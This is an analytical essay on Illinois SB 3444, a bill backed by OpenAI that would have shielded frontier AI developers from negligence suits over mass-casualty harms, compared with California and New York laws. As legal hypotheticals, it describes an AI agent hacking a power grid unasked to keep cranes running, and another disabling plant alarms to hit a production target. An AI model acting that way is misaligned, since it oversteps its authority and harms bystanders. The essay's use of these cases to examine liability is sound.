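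In December, President Trump took up state AI laws again with an executive order. It set up a task force to sue states over them and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for money from a federal broadband program, according to Transformer's *We’re in the dumbest timeline*. It also called for a recommendation to Congress on a federal framework, which would leave state child-safety laws alone. An earlier draft had criticised SB 53 specifically, but the final order did not.

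Transformer described the order as legally messy and said the AI industry hadn't wanted it, because years of court battles would leave companies less certain about which rules applied. The order also could not preempt state laws, so it fell short of what OpenAI had asked for in March.

In the same week, New York Governor Kathy Hochul sent legislators a version of RAISE that replaced the original text with language nearly identical to SB 53. AI companies and startups had been urging her to bring the bill closer to California's, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). Hochul's stated reason was that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

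New York governors can sign a bill on the understanding that legislators will amend it afterwards. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that Hochul at first treated her text as a best offer, but legislative leaders won some provisions back. She signed the bill on 19 December. The amendments became law on 27 March 2026 (LegiPlex, 2026), and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

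The final text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), is a little stricter than SB 53. Besides the shorter reporting deadline, it creates an office in the state's financial regulator, funded by large developers, that can write further reporting rules. A developer must describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and disclose the extent of outside evaluators' involvement with each new model. This is less than an audit, because the company chooses the evaluators and decides what they examine.

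The act also contains a deemed-compliance clause, much tighter than the one Lehane had proposed to Newsom. It covers only incident reports, and the state office must first designate a federal standard at least substantially equivalent to New York's. A developer that chooses the federal standard must declare its choice and send New York copies of its reports, and if it fails to meet that standard, it breaks New York law. Developers avoid duplicate paperwork, but the state can still enforce the rule.

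Only the Attorney General can sue over violations of the act, so the commuter gains no new claim. The act also preserves all her rights and remedies under existing law.

OpenAI supported the New York law, which Hochul had rewritten to resemble one the company had opposed three months earlier. Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that Lehane told the New York Times a single federal standard was still the best approach, but called the combination of New York and California "a big step in the right direction".

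OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had opposed the original bill. He and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz funded Leading the Future, a political group that released an ad attacking Bores in the week of Hochul's rewrite. Transformer's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* suggested that the group may have timed the ad to influence her. The group is separate from OpenAI, and Brockman's donations don't establish the company's policy. Bores complained to Fox News that "AI oligarchs" were trying to buy statehouses. In the same report, Julie Samuels, who heads the industry group Tech:NYC, defended the rewrite, saying that matching state laws would help create a "de facto national standard", an idea OpenAI took to other states in 2026.

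## What SB 3444 would have done

SB 3444 defined its central term, critical harm, in nearly the same words as the version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025. The New York bill required developers to guard against disasters that met the definition, while SB 3444 could have spared a developer from paying for them even if its carelessness had contributed to them. The Illinois General Assembly's *AI MODEL SAFETY* (2026) lists no amendments to the bill, so the six-page text Cunningham filed in February is the only version.

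### Which models and which disasters

SB 3444 defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computational operations or at a computing cost of more than $100 million. The RAISE text in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) required most models to meet both thresholds. The looser Illinois test would have extended the bill's protection to more companies, whereas a looser test in New York would have regulated more of them. PPC Land (2026), citing Wired, reported that the Illinois definition would probably cover OpenAI, Google, xAI, Anthropic and Meta.

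RAISE also defined the computing cost as the cost of the final training run at average cloud rates. SB 3444 had no such rule, so a developer just short of $100 million could have argued that failed runs and early experiments counted too. RAISE covered some smaller models made by distillation, which means training a small model on a larger one's output. SB 3444 didn't, so a company's cheap distilled models would mostly have stayed under ordinary negligence law while its most powerful model received the liability shield.

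The bill's liability shield would have protected only model developers. If a software firm built a laboratory assistant on another company's frontier model and failed to screen its customers, victims could still have sued the firm for negligence. The firm might then have had to pay all the damages itself, because a defendant usually can't make the developer share them unless the developer is also liable.

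To count as a critical harm, a disaster had to kill or seriously injure at least 100 people, or do at least $1 billion in damage to "rights in property", and a frontier model had to have caused or materially enabled it. The disaster also had to come about in one of two ways:

- someone created or used a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- the model, with no meaningful human intervention, did something that would be a crime if a human did it

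The crime had to be one that requires intent, recklessness or negligence. Soliciting or aiding such a crime also counted.

Criminal negligence is harder to show than the negligence that supports a lawsuit. Under *720 ILCS 5/4-7*, a person must fail to notice a "substantial and unjustifiable risk" and depart substantially from reasonable care. So an honest accident would not have been a critical harm. Suppose an agent running a chemical plant misreads a sensor, as a competent engineer might have, and the explosion injures 300 people. A human who made the same mistake would not have committed a crime, so the victims could sue the developer for negligence as usual. If the agent instead switched off the alarms to meet a production target, the developer could claim the bill's liability shield.

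At trial, this would have led the developer's lawyers to argue that its model's conduct was criminal, and the victims' lawyers to argue that it was an innocent mistake. Most crimes also depend on what the offender knew or wanted, and the bill gave courts no method for deciding what a model knew.

The bill had no rule on whether separate events could add up to one critical harm. California's SB 53 counts only damage from a single incident, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Under SB 3444, a developer whose agent had defrauded 200,000 people of $6,000 each could argue that their combined loss of $1.2 billion was one critical harm. If a court agreed, none of the victims could recover for the developer's negligence.

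### What the developer had to do in return

The shield was a single sentence in Section 10. It protected a developer that had not "intentionally or recklessly" caused the critical harm, provided that the developer had also:

- published a safety and security protocol on its website and followed it before releasing the model
- published a transparency report on its website when it released the model

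Munis wrote that the bill required a public safety plan but had no measure to enforce it. It would be more exact to call publication a condition of the liability shield. A developer could have chosen to publish nothing, but it would then have had no shield, and an injured person could have sued it for negligence as before.

The bill didn't define recklessness either. A court might have borrowed from the Illinois criminal code, where *720 ILCS 5/4-6* requires both conscious disregard of a serious risk and a gross deviation from what a reasonable person would do. The bill also required the recklessness to have caused the critical harm. For example, someone injured by nerve gas could not have proved this link with an email showing that managers had ignored warnings about customers' privacy.

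Section 15 listed what the protocol had to cover, in a "high-level summary":

- how the developer tests for foreseeable critical harms
- the thresholds at which it would consider a model a critical risk, how it checks whether a model has reached them, and what it might then do
- its safeguards, and how it judges whether they work
- whether and how it uses third parties to assess risks or safeguards
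- its cybersecurity, including how it protects the weights of unreleased models (the numbers that make up a trained model)
- how it monitors the models it deploys itself for critical harm, and how it would respond
- how it decides that a model's new risks call for more assessment

The bill required developers to describe all of these but set no minimum standard for any of them. A developer that tested for one afternoon and used no outside assessors could have satisfied Section 15 by disclosing those facts. RAISE as passed went further by requiring the protocol to describe protections that, if successfully implemented, would appropriately reduce the risk. SB 315, which Illinois enacted instead, requires an independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

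A weak protocol might still have hurt the developer. If it showed that the company knew about a serious danger and decided not to test for it, a plaintiff could have used it as evidence of recklessness. That would have given developers a reason to write vague protocols, which is easy to do in a high-level summary.

The transparency report could be even shorter. It had to identify the model, summarize the results of the assessments the protocol called for, and describe what the developer had done about any risks it found. The bill had no general ban on false statements in these documents, though a victim could argue that a report with invented results doesn't summarize the actual results and so doesn't meet the condition.

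Developers could have redacted both documents as necessary to protect model security, trade secrets and "proprietary information", which the bill did not define. California's SB 53 also allows redactions, but AGORA's text of the law requires the company to describe and justify them where it safely can, and to keep the complete version for five years. RAISE as passed gave the Attorney General access to a nearly complete version. Under SB 3444, outsiders might not have seen the redacted passages until a lawsuit forced the company to hand them over.

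All of this probably would not have changed much at the largest companies. California's legislature found in SB 53 that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, and by 2026 California required them to. Illinois would therefore have offered them protection from lawsuits largely in exchange for documents that already existed.

### 250 victims, then 90

Suppose a developer publishes a respectable protocol and follows it. Its staff test whether the model will help make a chemical weapon, but only in English. Competitors test in a dozen languages, and nobody at the company has thought about the gap. A man asks the model in Portuguese, gets working instructions, and releases gas in a concert hall, seriously injuring 250 people.

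SB 3444 could have prevented victims from recovering damages from a developer even when a jury could reasonably find it negligent. For example, if an attacker seriously injured more than 100 people with a chemical weapon, the victims would have received nothing from the developer as long as it had published its documents and nobody there had consciously disregarded the risk.

Now suppose the ventilation is better and the gas seriously injures 90 people. There is no critical harm, so the shield doesn't apply and all 90 can sue for negligence. If they win an average of $2 million each, the developer owes $180 million. At the same average, the developer would owe $500 million for the larger attack under ordinary law, but nothing under SB 3444. Its potential liability therefore grows with the number of victims until there are 100, when the shield removes it.

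The 100-person threshold would have given the developer an unusual incentive to argue that more people had been badly hurt, and the victims an incentive to argue that fewer had. The bill left room for this dispute because it didn't define "serious injury". The total could also have changed over time. If 97 people had sued for negligence and three others developed lung disease a year later, the developer could have argued that the shield now applied to everyone.

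Read literally, the bill shielded the developer only from claims for the critical harm itself, in this case the deaths and serious injuries. A man who left the hall with a cough could still sue for negligence, and so could the café next door if it lost $40,000 of stock, but a woman with severe lung damage could not. A court would probably have looked for a way around that result, but there is no obvious one in the wording.

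The developer could also have relied on the definition of critical harm and kept its usual defense. It would first argue that the model made no real difference because the attacker could have found the instructions elsewhere. If the jury instead found that the model had materially enabled the attack, that finding would help establish a critical harm and so trigger the liability shield.

### A $1.4 billion attack, with and without a human

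A shipping company assigns an AI agent to reduce delays at a port. The agent, without being asked, breaks into the regional power grid's control system to keep the cranes running. It destroys transformers and factory machinery worth $1.4 billion. The developer had been careless in testing how the model responds to obstacles.

This is a critical harm because no human intervened and a human who did the same thing would have committed several crimes. If the developer had met the other conditions, the grid operator and the factories could not recover damages from the developer for negligence. They could still sue the shipping company, but it may not have been negligent and may be unable to pay $1.4 billion.

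If a criminal instead used the same model to attack the same grid, choosing the targets and approving each step, the damage would be identical. But a cyberattack isn't one of the four listed kinds of weapon, and a human would plainly be involved. On the most natural reading, the attack would not count as a critical harm, so the victims could sue the developer for negligence.

The bill would have protected developers when an AI agent acted alone, which is when victims have the stronger claim against them. If a criminal directs the attack, the developer can argue that the criminal's choices broke the chain of causation, but it can't argue this when no criminal was involved. California's AB 316 stops developers from using the AI's autonomy as a defense, whereas SB 3444 would have made proving that autonomy useful to them.

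Many real attacks would fall between these two. A hacker might type one sentence naming a target and leave the agent to do everything else. The bill didn't define how much human involvement was "meaningful", so either side could have made a case.

The words about aiding a crime are also ambiguous. A developer could claim that its model had aided the hacker and that no human had intervened between the hacker's question and the model's answer. If a court accepted this, the shield would cover many attacks that humans direct. The victims could answer that a hacker who chooses targets and approves each step is obviously intervening, and that the words about aiding would still have a purpose under a narrower reading, because an agent might decide on its own to help somebody commit a crime. The victims have the stronger argument, but the drafters could have prevented the dispute. SB 3444 had no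 equivalent of the separate rule in RAISE as passed for harm by an "intervening human actor", which was based on whether the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable and whether better safeguards could have prevented or mitigated the harm.

### Getting the shield without publishing anything

Munis described the bill as giving developers protection if they published a safety plan and avoided recklessness. The bill also let developers skip publishing the plan in several situations, which PPC Land reported but Munis didn't.

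| Route to the shield | What the developer had to do | Did SB 3444 require it to publish its protocol? | Did SB 3444 require it to follow its protocol? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard conditions | Publish a protocol and a transparency report | Yes | Yes, before release |
| Similar earlier model | Evaluate the earlier model and reasonably foresee no material difference | No | No |
| European code | Produce a protocol and agree to be bound by the code | No | No |
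| Federal agreement | Produce a protocol, sign a qualifying agreement and certify it to the Attorney General | No | No |
| Another state's law | Comply with a substantially similar framework | Only if the other state did | Only if the other state did |

The exemption for similar models has a sensible purpose, since developers update their models often and new documents for a minor fix wouldn't make anyone safer. SB 53 avoids this paperwork by requiring a new report only for a new or substantially modified model. SB 3444's exemption was broader. It could cover an entirely new model, and it removed the protocol requirement as well as the report.

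The exemption depended on what the developer reasonably foresaw, so a company could use it without testing the new model. A plaintiff could argue that the developer's expectation was unreasonable. For example, a developer that had just doubled a model's training data could hardly claim to expect no change. Small steps would be harder to challenge. A developer might evaluate model A, then release B and C, each slightly more capable than the last. If it never evaluated B, it would have to compare C with A, and the gap might be too large. But if it evaluated B privately, it could compare C with B, then D with C, and release a much more dangerous model several steps later without publishing anything new.

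Section 10(b) gave developers two ways to be deemed compliant. These resemble what Lehane had asked Newsom for in August 2025, except that here they led to protection from lawsuits. Both required the developer to have "produced" a protocol in a manner substantially similar to the act, a condition the bill's official synopsis omits. A developer can produce a protocol without publishing or following it.

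For the European route, the developer had to agree to be bound by the safety and security requirements under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, which provides for the Code of Practice. Agreeing was enough, so a developer that later broke the code would still have met this condition, though European regulators might act against it.

For the federal route, the developer had to sign an agreement that:

- gave an agency access to its frontier models for research and evaluation
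- facilitated evaluations, such as assessments of cyber and biological risks
- allowed the government to release information about evaluations of publicly released models

The agency didn't have to test the model that later caused the disaster, or publish anything, and the model didn't have to do well.

### Whether deemed compliance also excused recklessness

A developer that took either route would have been "deemed to have complied with subsection (a)". That subsection contains both the publication requirements and the condition that the developer did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly. On a broad reading, a developer that signed the European code would have been protected even if it had been reckless.

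Suppose a federal agency tests a model and warns the developer that it reliably helps novices make nerve gas. The developer releases it anyway, and an attacker uses it to injure 250 people. If deemed compliance replaced only the paperwork requirements, the victims would have an excellent case, because the company knew about the danger and ignored it. If it replaced everything in subsection (a), the agreement under which the agency tested the model would also protect the company from liability for ignoring the warning.

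The bill's wording gives the broad reading some support. A few lines earlier, an exemption for similar models excused developers only from "paragraphs (1) and (2)", the publication requirements. The drafters could have repeated that wording here, but they referred to the whole subsection.

The narrow reading is still more plausible. A company can comply with a rule about publishing documents, but it would be odd to say it complied with not having recklessly caused a disaster that hasn't happened yet. The broad reading would also protect a developer that caused mass deaths on purpose, which probably no legislator wanted. And Illinois courts interpret at least some immunities narrowly. In *Van Meter v. Darien Park District*, the Illinois Supreme Court said it strictly construes the statute protecting local governments from lawsuits because that statute departs from the common law, as SB 3444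 would have. Even so, the narrow reading was not certain enough for a victim to rely on, and replacing two words would have settled the question.

### Compliance in California as a pass in Illinois

Section 25(b) would have treated a developer as complying with the whole act if it complied with another state's "substantially similar" framework. The obvious candidate was California's SB 53, which requires a framework covering most of the same topics, including risk thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and cybersecurity. If a court agreed that the two were similar, a large developer could have obtained the Illinois shield just by continuing to follow California law.

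California's SB 53, by contrast, preserves every right and remedy that victims already had, so a developer that complies fully can still lose a negligence suit there. SB 53 also has a deemed-compliance rule, but it covers only incident reports.

Section 25(b) at least required actual compliance, while the European route required only an agreement. But it raised the recklessness problem again, because complying with "this Act" could also mean meeting every condition of the liability shield.

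### A developer that ignores its own protocol

Suppose a developer promises in its published protocol that outside chemists will test each model before release. The developer is behind schedule and skips the test. An attacker then uses the model to make a chemical weapon that injures 250 people.

Under the standard conditions, the developer loses the shield because it didn't follow its protocol before release, but that doesn't make it liable. The victims would have to sue under ordinary negligence law. They could cite the broken promise as strong evidence of carelessness, but they would still have to prove that the test the developer skipped would probably have made a difference. Illinois could not fine the company for skipping the test, while California could seek up to $1 million under SB 53.

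If the company had signed the European code, it might have kept the liability shield, because Section 10(b) required only that it produce a protocol, which it had done, and agree to be bound by the code. The skipped test would then matter mainly as evidence of recklessness. A manager who overruled the safety team's written objection may have been reckless, but one who forgot to schedule the chemists probably wasn't. The California route would not help this developer, because a company that breaks its own framework violates SB 53.

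The developer had to follow its protocol "prior to the release" of the model. If it ran every test it promised, released the model, and six months later disbanded the team that watches for users asking about nerve agents, victims would still have to prove recklessness. Section 15 required the protocol to describe this monitoring, but Section 10 didn't make the shield depend on the developer continuing it. This is a large gap for a model that stays on sale for a year or more.

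### Penalties, and the clause that ended the act

A developer that used the federal route had to file a certification with the Attorney General. The only violation the bill described was making a materially false or misleading statement in that certification or omitting a material fact. The bill stated no penalty for this and didn't specify whether the developer would lose the shield. If the agreement failed to meet the three conditions, the developer presumably never qualified. A developer that had a valid agreement but forgot to file could have argued that it kept its protection. Under SB 315, by contrast, the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026).

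Section 25(a) would have ended the whole act, including its liability shield, if the federal government enacted a law or adopted regulations with "overlapping requirements" for frontier developers. This could have hurt the companies that the bill protected. For example, Congress might have required developers to report serious incidents to a federal agency without limiting lawsuits. If that counted as overlapping, developers would have gained a federal duty and lost the state shield, so Illinois victims could again have sued them for negligence. Developers would have benefited from the clause only if the federal law included its own shield or displaced state tort law.

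The bill didn't specify how much overlap was enough or who would decide. SB 53 is more cautious and stops applying only to the extent that federal law preempts it. The White House's March 2026 framework urged Congress to override state AI laws, but it would not have triggered the Illinois clause because it was a set of recommendations, as PPC Land noted.

The bill also had no rule for cases that spanned the change. If a developer released a model in 2027, an attacker used it in 2028, Congress acted in 2029 and the victims sued in 2030, a court would have had to decide which year determined whether the shield applied. The developer would argue that it had published its documents in reliance on the shield, and the victims would point to the words "shall no longer apply".

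### Who has to prove what, and where

SB 3444 didn't assign the burden of proof. *Van Meter* suggests that much of it would have fallen on the developer. In that case, a couple sued several local governments after a new park allegedly caused their house to flood, and the governments claimed immunity. The Illinois Supreme Court held that a government has to raise and prove its immunity, and reversed the dismissal of the couple's claims. The decision concerned public bodies, so it is only an analogy.

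Illinois's pandemic rules are a closer parallel because they covered private companies. In 2024 the state's supreme court held that an executive order had given health facilities that assisted the state immunity from ordinary negligence claims, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's *James v. Geneva Nursing Home and Rehabilitation Center, LLC* (2024). The law firm Heyl Royster explains that a facility must meet certain conditions and prove certain facts to benefit. The families in that case alleged both negligence and willful misconduct after residents died of COVID-19, and the nursing home moved to dismiss the negligence claims. Suits under SB 3444 would probably have followed the same pattern, with the developer seeking to dismiss the negligence claim and the victims trying to preserve a recklessness claim.

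A developer can easily prove that it published a document, but it is much harder to prove that nobody at the company consciously disregarded a risk. A court might have required the victims to prove that somebody did, and they would have needed internal records to do so. Illinois lets a defendant seek early dismissal on the ground of immunity, but only for legal questions and easily proved facts. Whether a company followed its protocol is neither, so many victims would probably have got some access to the company's files before a judge ruled on immunity.

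The bill had no rule on lawsuits outside Illinois. A person injured in Chicago could sue a California developer in California, and the court there would have to choose which state's law to apply. Courts generally give great weight to where the injury happened, so the California court might apply the Illinois liability shield. If the injury happened in Indiana, an Indiana court would have little reason to apply an Illinois statute. A pathogen released at O'Hare airport could injure people in 20 states, and the developer might be protected from lawsuits by passengers who fell ill in Chicago but not by those who fell ill after returning to other states.

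## OpenAI's testimony of April 2026 and what it argued

In April 2026 OpenAI defended SB 3444 as a way to reduce risk, avoid conflicting state rules, prepare for federal standards and keep the United States ahead in AI. In its reported statements from that month, OpenAI did not defend the liability shield, although the shield was the bill's main legal effect.

### The hearing on 9 April

The Senate subcommittee on AI and social media met online on Thursday 9 April. Cunningham chaired the meeting and presented his own bill, SB 3444. Cutinello reported him as saying that the day's hearing and another on Friday were meant to listen to testimony and find the best path forward. The senators had nearly 50 bills to cover in the two sessions, so SB 3444 probably got little of their time.

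Some of the other bills would have made AI companies easier to sue. Senator Sue Rezin, a Republican from Morris, presented a bill making companies liable when a chatbot's wrong or dangerous information caused physical or financial harm. "Large corporations shouldn't be allowed to hide behind a computer algorithm," Rezin said, according to Schweikert. Senator Mary Edly-Allen, a Democrat from Libertyville, presented SB 3312, which would have required frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency management agency. Cutinello mentions no liability protection in that bill. A developer that mainly wanted Illinois to adopt transparency rules could therefore have supported SB 3312 instead.

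Caitlin Niedermeyer testified for OpenAI in support of SB 3444. It is unclear whether Niedermeyer spoke to the senators, sent them a written statement or did both. The Illinois General Assembly's notice allowed approved witnesses to take part over Zoom, but Cutinello's report of the hearing names no OpenAI witness. Some witnesses did both; the Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association, published its policy director's oral testimony and a separate written version.

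According to Miller, Niedermeyer confirmed to the Senate in May that OpenAI had testified in April. But no recording or full text of the testimony appears to be public, so assessments of it have to rely on press reports and the company's later statements.

### A bill that began with OpenAI

Cutinello described SB 3444 as "an initiative of OpenAI". In a statehouse, that phrase usually means that an outside organization brought an idea to a legislator, who agreed to sponsor it. The phrase doesn't establish whether OpenAI drafted the whole bill or suggested the general idea and left the details to Cunningham's office.

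The bill's contents fit the description well. Lehane had proposed its European and federal routes to deemed compliance to Governor Newsom in August 2025, and he had asked the Trump administration for liability protections that March. Together, the two requests come quite close to SB 3444. This evidence is circumstantial, and it is stronger for the deemed-compliance clauses than for the liability shield because the March request was so vague.

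OpenAI also had opportunities to ask for changes. Moore (2026) reported in *Behind the scenes of Illinois’ AI regulatory negotiations* that OpenAI and Anthropic both had lobbyists in Springfield, the state capital, and took part in private discussions about AI legislation. Nobody amended SB 3444 in the nine weeks between Cunningham's filing and the hearing. OpenAI may have asked Cunningham privately to remove the shield, but there is no public sign that it did.

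### Less risk, with the technology still available

According to Munis, an OpenAI spokesperson told Wired that the company supported the bill's approach because it reduced "the risk of serious harm from the most advanced AI systems" while letting people and businesses have the technology.

This seems to be the source of a looser summary of OpenAI's position, that SB 3444 "balances innovation and safety". The spokesperson's quoted words are about access to AI, not innovation, which OpenAI discussed in connection with American leadership. The summary merges the two points and makes them sound like a judgment on the bill's liability rule, but OpenAI's reported statements did not offer one.

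Only the clauses on published documents might have reduced risk. Writing down a testing plan can expose gaps in it, and publishing the plan lets outsiders criticize it. But Illinois would have gained little from a second set of documents much like those California already required.

The shield could also have increased risk. Suppose a developer could cut the chance of an attack that does $5 billion of harm from 2 percent to 1 percent by spending $20 million on better screening of chemistry questions. That would prevent $50 million of harm on average, more than twice the cost of the screening. Under negligence law, the developer has a financial reason to buy it, because a jury could find that a careful company would have done so. Under SB 3444, a developer that had met the other conditions would owe the victims nothing, even if it had never considered the screening.

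If the developer's managers had instead worked through these figures and decided to save the money, a memo recording that decision might have been good evidence of recklessness. So the developer would have been safer from lawsuits if nobody did the calculation.

The example makes negligence law look more effective than it is. Victims might fail to prove causation, and no company can pay damages larger than its assets and insurance. Developers also have reasons besides lawsuits to avoid helping with a massacre, including their reputation and the consciences of their staff. The shield might therefore have had only a modest effect on safety. Still, it would have worked against OpenAI's stated goal for the bill, and the published documents would have had to make up for that.

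OpenAI had a better case on access. A developer might withhold a useful model for fear of paying for one customer's crime, and a liability shield removes that fear. But in April 2026, people in Illinois could already use frontier models from several companies, all of which were subject to ordinary negligence law. In its reported statements, OpenAI did not name a product it was withholding from the state because of liability, or threaten to withhold one.

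The bill also did less for businesses than the spokesperson suggested, because its liability shield did not cover firms that built products on a developer's model. After a disaster, victims who could no longer sue OpenAI for negligence would have had more reason to sue those firms.

### Avoiding a patchwork of state rules

OpenAI also argued that states should avoid creating a patchwork of rules, as it had told California in 2024 and 2025. Others at the April hearings agreed. According to Cutinello, Jarrett Catlin of TechNet, a technology industry group, warned that Illinois could become a "compliance outlier" and that some companies might stop operating there. Catlin added that smaller companies struggle to keep up with different state laws.

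The bill's deemed-compliance clauses addressed this, since a company with a compliance program in California might not have had to write anything new for Illinois. But the clauses would have been more useful if SB 3444 had required companies to publish a protocol. Because publishing was optional, they only gave companies that had already done similar work elsewhere an easier way to get the liability shield.

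Cutinello described the European and federal routes as requirements. This makes the patchwork argument sound stronger, because real requirements could conflict with those in other states.

SB 3444 would have added to the patchwork of state laws on liability, because California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both leave victims' existing rights unchanged. If Illinois had passed the bill, people with the same injuries from the same attack could have had different rights in Chicago and New York. Tort law already varies by state, but usually not on something as basic as whether a victim can sue for negligence.

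### A path to federal standards

There is some tension in OpenAI asking a state to legislate because it prefers federal rules. OpenAI argued that a state law could prepare the way for federal ones. It told Fortune that it would keep working with states in the absence of federal legislation and hoped that their laws would "inform a national framework", Munis reported. In May, Niedermeyer likewise cited a path to harmonization with emerging national standards as a reason for the April testimony.

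On the day of the hearing, the Business Software Alliance, which counts OpenAI among its more than 40 members, argued more firmly for federal legislation. In *Testimony of Meghan Pensyl*, Pensyl (2026) told the subcommittee that frontier safety laws raise national security issues and that the country should address them in a single national law. OpenAI had said much the same about SB 1047 in 2024, but by April 2026 it was more willing than the Alliance to have a state act first.

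Two provisions of the bill supported the harmonization argument. The federal route would have helped federal evaluators learn about frontier models, which could help Congress write a law. Another clause would have ended the act once federal rules overlapped with it, so developers would not have had to follow an old Illinois rule alongside a new federal one.

But there was very little federal law to harmonize with. A developer's agreement with an agency is a contract whose terms depend on what the two sides want. SB 3444 set minimum terms for access and evaluation but didn't require a developer to fix anything the evaluators found. If several states had copied the bill, they would have spread a standard consisting of optional paperwork and protection from negligence suits. Congress might have adopted something similar or reacted against it.

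Federal testing agreements are voluntary, so a state that wants companies to sign them has to offer something in return, and the shield could have served that purpose. But freedom from most lawsuits over a catastrophe is a very large reward, probably larger than OpenAI needed, since it had already committed to federal evaluations in 2025 without a reward. Illinois could instead have let courts presume that a developer had taken reasonable care if outside testers had checked the model and the developer had fixed the problems they found. Victims could then have tried to rebut the presumption with evidence of carelessness.

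### American leadership

OpenAI's statement to Fortune ended with the hope that a national framework would "help ensure the U.S. continues to lead". The reasoning is that Illinois would pass a law, other states would pass similar ones, Congress would turn them into a national framework, and the framework would help American companies stay ahead. Each step is possible, but SB 3444 could directly achieve only the first.

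The bill's text did not favor American companies. It defined a developer as any person or organization that had trained a frontier model, so a Chinese company could have published a protocol and received the same protection. In practice, the shield might have helped American companies more, because an Illinois victim can collect a judgment much more easily from a company in San Francisco than from one in Hangzhou. Lehane had made a similar point about state regulation in March 2025.

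How much this would matter depends on what liability costs American developers, and OpenAI's reported statements included no figure. The shield covered only critical harms, and no frontier developer had yet paid damages for one, so the cost in 2026 would have come mostly from insurance premiums and caution about new releases. Neither is trivial, but it would take evidence to show that they were slowing American companies relative to Chinese ones.

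### Whether the arguments needed the liability shield

Most of OpenAI's case would have applied equally to a bill without a liability shield. Such a bill could have required developers to publish their safety frameworks, accepted equivalent documents from other jurisdictions and deferred to federal law. OpenAI told Fortune that it supported transparency, citing its work with legislators in California and New York on safety frameworks and penalties for noncompliance. Both states had enacted penalties without shielding anyone from lawsuits, while SB 3444 included a shield and set no penalties.

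SB 3444 could not have worked without the shield. If senators had deleted only the sentence in Section 10(a) that protected developers, Sections 15 and 20 would still have described a protocol and a transparency report, but only as ways to meet conditions that no longer existed. The European route would have counted developers as complying with the deleted sentence. The only remaining duty would have been for a developer with a qualifying federal agreement to file a certificate with the Attorney General. To make the rest of the bill work, senators would have had to rewrite the conditions as requirements and add a penalty.

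This makes it hard to treat the shield as a side issue that OpenAI could overlook while supporting the rest of the bill. The senators were not due to vote on SB 3444 at the April hearing, and organizations often support a bill at that stage because they like its direction and expect legislators to rewrite it. But a witness can use testimony to ask for a major provision to be removed. Nothing reported from April suggests that OpenAI did so, and its statement to Wired praised the bill's approach without any reservation about liability.

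OpenAI also did not make the best argument for the shield, at least in the statements reporters quoted. Schweikert reported that Catlin asked for "clear incentives for responsible behavior" instead of a single compliance regime for everyone, which came closer. Catlin may have been talking about AI bills in general, but SB 3444 did work through an incentive. The state would reward developers for publishing what it specified, and companies could ignore the offer if they found the reward too small. An advocate could add that the victims of a catastrophe might get little from a long lawsuit anyway, so the state was giving up less than it seemed. But SB 3444 let developers qualify with a weak protocol, so it rewarded them for producing documents and not necessarily for behaving responsibly.

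The industry could object to harsh liability rules without asking for a shield from liability. Pensyl criticized strict liability and product liability for judging companies by outcomes rather than conduct, and was more favorable to a "duty of care", which is roughly the negligence standard that SB 3444 would have removed for the largest disasters. Pensyl's written testimony did not mention SB 3444, and a trade association doesn't speak for every member on every bill. But on liability, Pensyl asked the senators for much less than SB 3444 would have given OpenAI.

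### What Wired called a shift

Wired's report on OpenAI's support for the bill contained two claims that later accounts tended to treat as one. Miller reproduced the passage on 10 April, the day after the hearing.

Wired's reporter wrote that the effort "seems to mark a shift in OpenAI's legislative strategy" and that the company had until then "largely played defense" by opposing bills that could have made AI labs liable for harm. Wired did not attribute this judgment to anyone else.

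According to Wired, several AI policy experts said SB 3444 was "a more extreme measure than bills OpenAI has supported in the past". The passage doesn't name the experts or explain what they meant by extreme, though in context they probably meant that the bill was more protective of developers. Even if they were right, OpenAI may not have changed its strategy, since a company can pursue the same aim with a bolder bill.

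PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* soon dropped Wired's qualifier "seems" and described the company's support as marking "a notable shift" from defending itself against restrictive bills.

The reporter's description of the earlier period is roughly right but leaves out a good deal. OpenAI didn't mention SB 1047's liability clauses in its letter against the bill, and SB 53, which it also resisted, had none, so liability can't have been its only concern. The company had also already gone beyond defense in March 2025, when it asked the federal government for liability protections. The new step in April 2026 was testifying for a specific state bill that would have given developers such protection.

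The experts' comparison is easier to check. Before SB 3444, the main state frontier safety law OpenAI had supported was New York's rewritten RAISE Act. SB 3444 protected developers more. It lacked that law's mandatory safety framework and penalties, and it would have barred negligence suits that the New York law did not restrict.

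## How the bill and OpenAI's support were received

Experts beyond those who spoke to Wired also found SB 3444 extreme. Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at LawAI, called it a contender for "worst state AI bill of all time", according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*. Gabriel Weil, the Touro law professor, told Munis that its approach was "pretty indefensible". Neither Munis nor PPC Land quoted anyone outside OpenAI who defended the liability shield, but both spoke mostly to people who already wanted stronger rules. Weil, for example, had worked with lawmakers in New York and Rhode Island on bills to make AI developers more liable.

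### What the threat of a lawsuit does

Critics mainly objected that the shield would give developers less reason to prevent disasters. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project argued that common-law liability is the main form of accountability AI companies already face. That was a fair description of Illinois in April 2026, when the state had no frontier safety law. California had one, but its maximum penalty was $1 million per violation. A careless developer that owed $500 million to the victims of a gas attack would pay 500 times that.

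Weil told Politico that AI companies need the threat of liability to "give them incentive to worry about those risks", PPC Land reported. An essay published by LawAI also argues for liability, on the grounds that governments have limited expertise in managing AI risks and people disagree widely about how large those risks are. A regulator has to judge the size of the risks and how to manage them before writing a detailed rule. With liability, each developer can rely on its own estimate of the danger and choose its own precautions, but it may have to pay if it gets them wrong.

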